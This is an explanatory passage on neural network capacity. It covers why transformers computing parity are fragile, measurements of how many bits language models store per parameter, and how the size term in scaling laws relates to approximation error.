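Attention takes averages, and a single bit barely affects an average over a long input. If the bits are 1 and −1, flipping one of 100 changes their mean by only 0.02. To compute parity, the network has to turn each of these small differences into the opposite answer. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalisation, which divides a layer's values by their standard deviation. When the values are nearly equal, their standard deviation is very small, so dividing by it magnifies small differences, but also the effect of any small error in the weights.

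Hahn and Rofin proved that this fragility is unavoidable. Take a transformer whose outputs are 1 or −1 and change its weights by a small random amount. If the network is wide compared with its number of layers, then in the limit of long inputs

$$\text{mean squared change in the output}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}$$

For parity, the right-hand side is 1 however small the change to the weights. That is as large as the error of a network that always outputs 0. Weights that compute parity are therefore isolated, meaning that almost any small change to them spoils the answers on long enough inputs. For majority and the first bit, by contrast, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer.

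They tested this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. For parity, the trained networks became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer. For the other functions, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose with length. In runs that learned the parity of 25 bits, fragility jumped just as the error fell to zero.

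This obstacle differs from the one that makes gradient descent fail on hidden parities, where the gradient contains almost no information about which bits matter. Here the parity covers every bit, so the network has no hidden subset to find. Hahn and Rofin also discarded runs that failed to fit the function, so their measurements describe the solutions, not how often training finds them. Their theorem covers transformers in which every position can attend to every other, which most language models don't allow. They leave the training process to future work.

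Parity becomes easy when the network writes down a running answer after each bit, because each step then depends only on the previous answer and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin found that fragility stayed low in this setting, even for strings of about 300 bits. Written steps can therefore improve performance on a task that the network could already represent in one pass, so an improvement from a chain of thought doesn't prove that the model lacked capacity without it.

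### How many bits fit in a parameter?

Capacity has to matter when a model memorises unrelated facts. Suppose each fact has 1,024 equally likely answers, so storing it takes 10 bits. A model with a million parameters (weights) of 8 bits each has only 8 million bits, so it can't store a million such facts, however we train it.

In practice, models store less than this limit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on artificial facts in a form like "USA, capital, Washington D.C.". They found that the models could store 2 bits per parameter, even after reducing each parameter to 8 bits. At that rate, the million-parameter model would hold about 200,000 of the ten-bit facts, compared with the absolute limit of 800,000. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain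 combined.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage with random data. Such data has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. The number of stored bits is the size of the data minus the number of bits still needed to reconstruct it with the model's help. As the data set grew, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could store about 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes.

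Models trained on ordinary text memorised more until they filled their available capacity. After that, they memorised less of each example and began to generalise. Limited capacity can evidently accompany better generalisation, even though it restricts how much a model remembers.

But the number of bits per parameter varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on small transformers that had to memorise random labels. Storage again grew in proportion to size across six widths, but at only 0.78 bits per parameter. Differences in task, architecture and training settings could all have contributed to the lower figure.

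These differences matter when people use storage to estimate a model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of closed models from the facts they can recall, taking 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the usual range. If a model had stored 14 billion bits, its estimated size would be 7 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, 3.9 billion at 3.6 bits, and 18 billion at 0.78 bits.

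The measurements also depend on training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding the name of the source website to each training document significantly increased how much knowledge a model stored. The architecture could represent the same functions with or without the names, so the extra storage came from better learning. A measured storage capacity therefore shows what a particular kind of training achieves, and is only a lower limit on what the architecture could hold.

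### The size term in scaling laws

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known formula in 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated its constants in 2024:

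$$L(N,D)=1.817+\frac{482.0}{N^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085}{D^{0.3658}}$$

The first number is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The next term, the size term, falls as the model grows, and the last falls as the data grow. For 100 billion training tokens, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
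| 100 million | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.81 |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 0.20 | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters removes about 55 per cent of the size term. The smallest model would gain much more from extra parameters than from extra data. Unlimited parameters would reduce the largest model's loss by only 0.16. The constants depend on the models and data in the fit, so these figures don't apply directly to current systems.

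Researchers fit scaling laws to the losses of trained models, so the size term measures what training achieves with N parameters and unlimited data. The approximation error, the part of the error that capacity limits directly, depends instead on the best possible weights. If small models are also harder to train well, the size term includes the resulting error too. If the formula holds for unlimited data, the approximation error can be no larger than the size term, but it could be much smaller.

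One way to test whether the size term reflects a limit on what the model can represent is to keep the architecture and size fixed and improve the training. If the loss on the same kind of text falls below 1.817 plus the size term, part of that term didn't reflect such a limit. Ba and Caruana's shallow speech networks improved in this way when trained to imitate better networks.

### Failure is easier to explain than success

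Missing capacity can explain why a network fails, but showing that it does requires an argument that covers every setting of the weights, like the one Kam and colleagues give for the product ab. A failed training run isn't enough, because training can miss a solution that exists, as it often does with parity. Sufficient capacity doesn't by itself explain why a network succeeds, because it means only that a good setting of the weights exists, not that training will find it.
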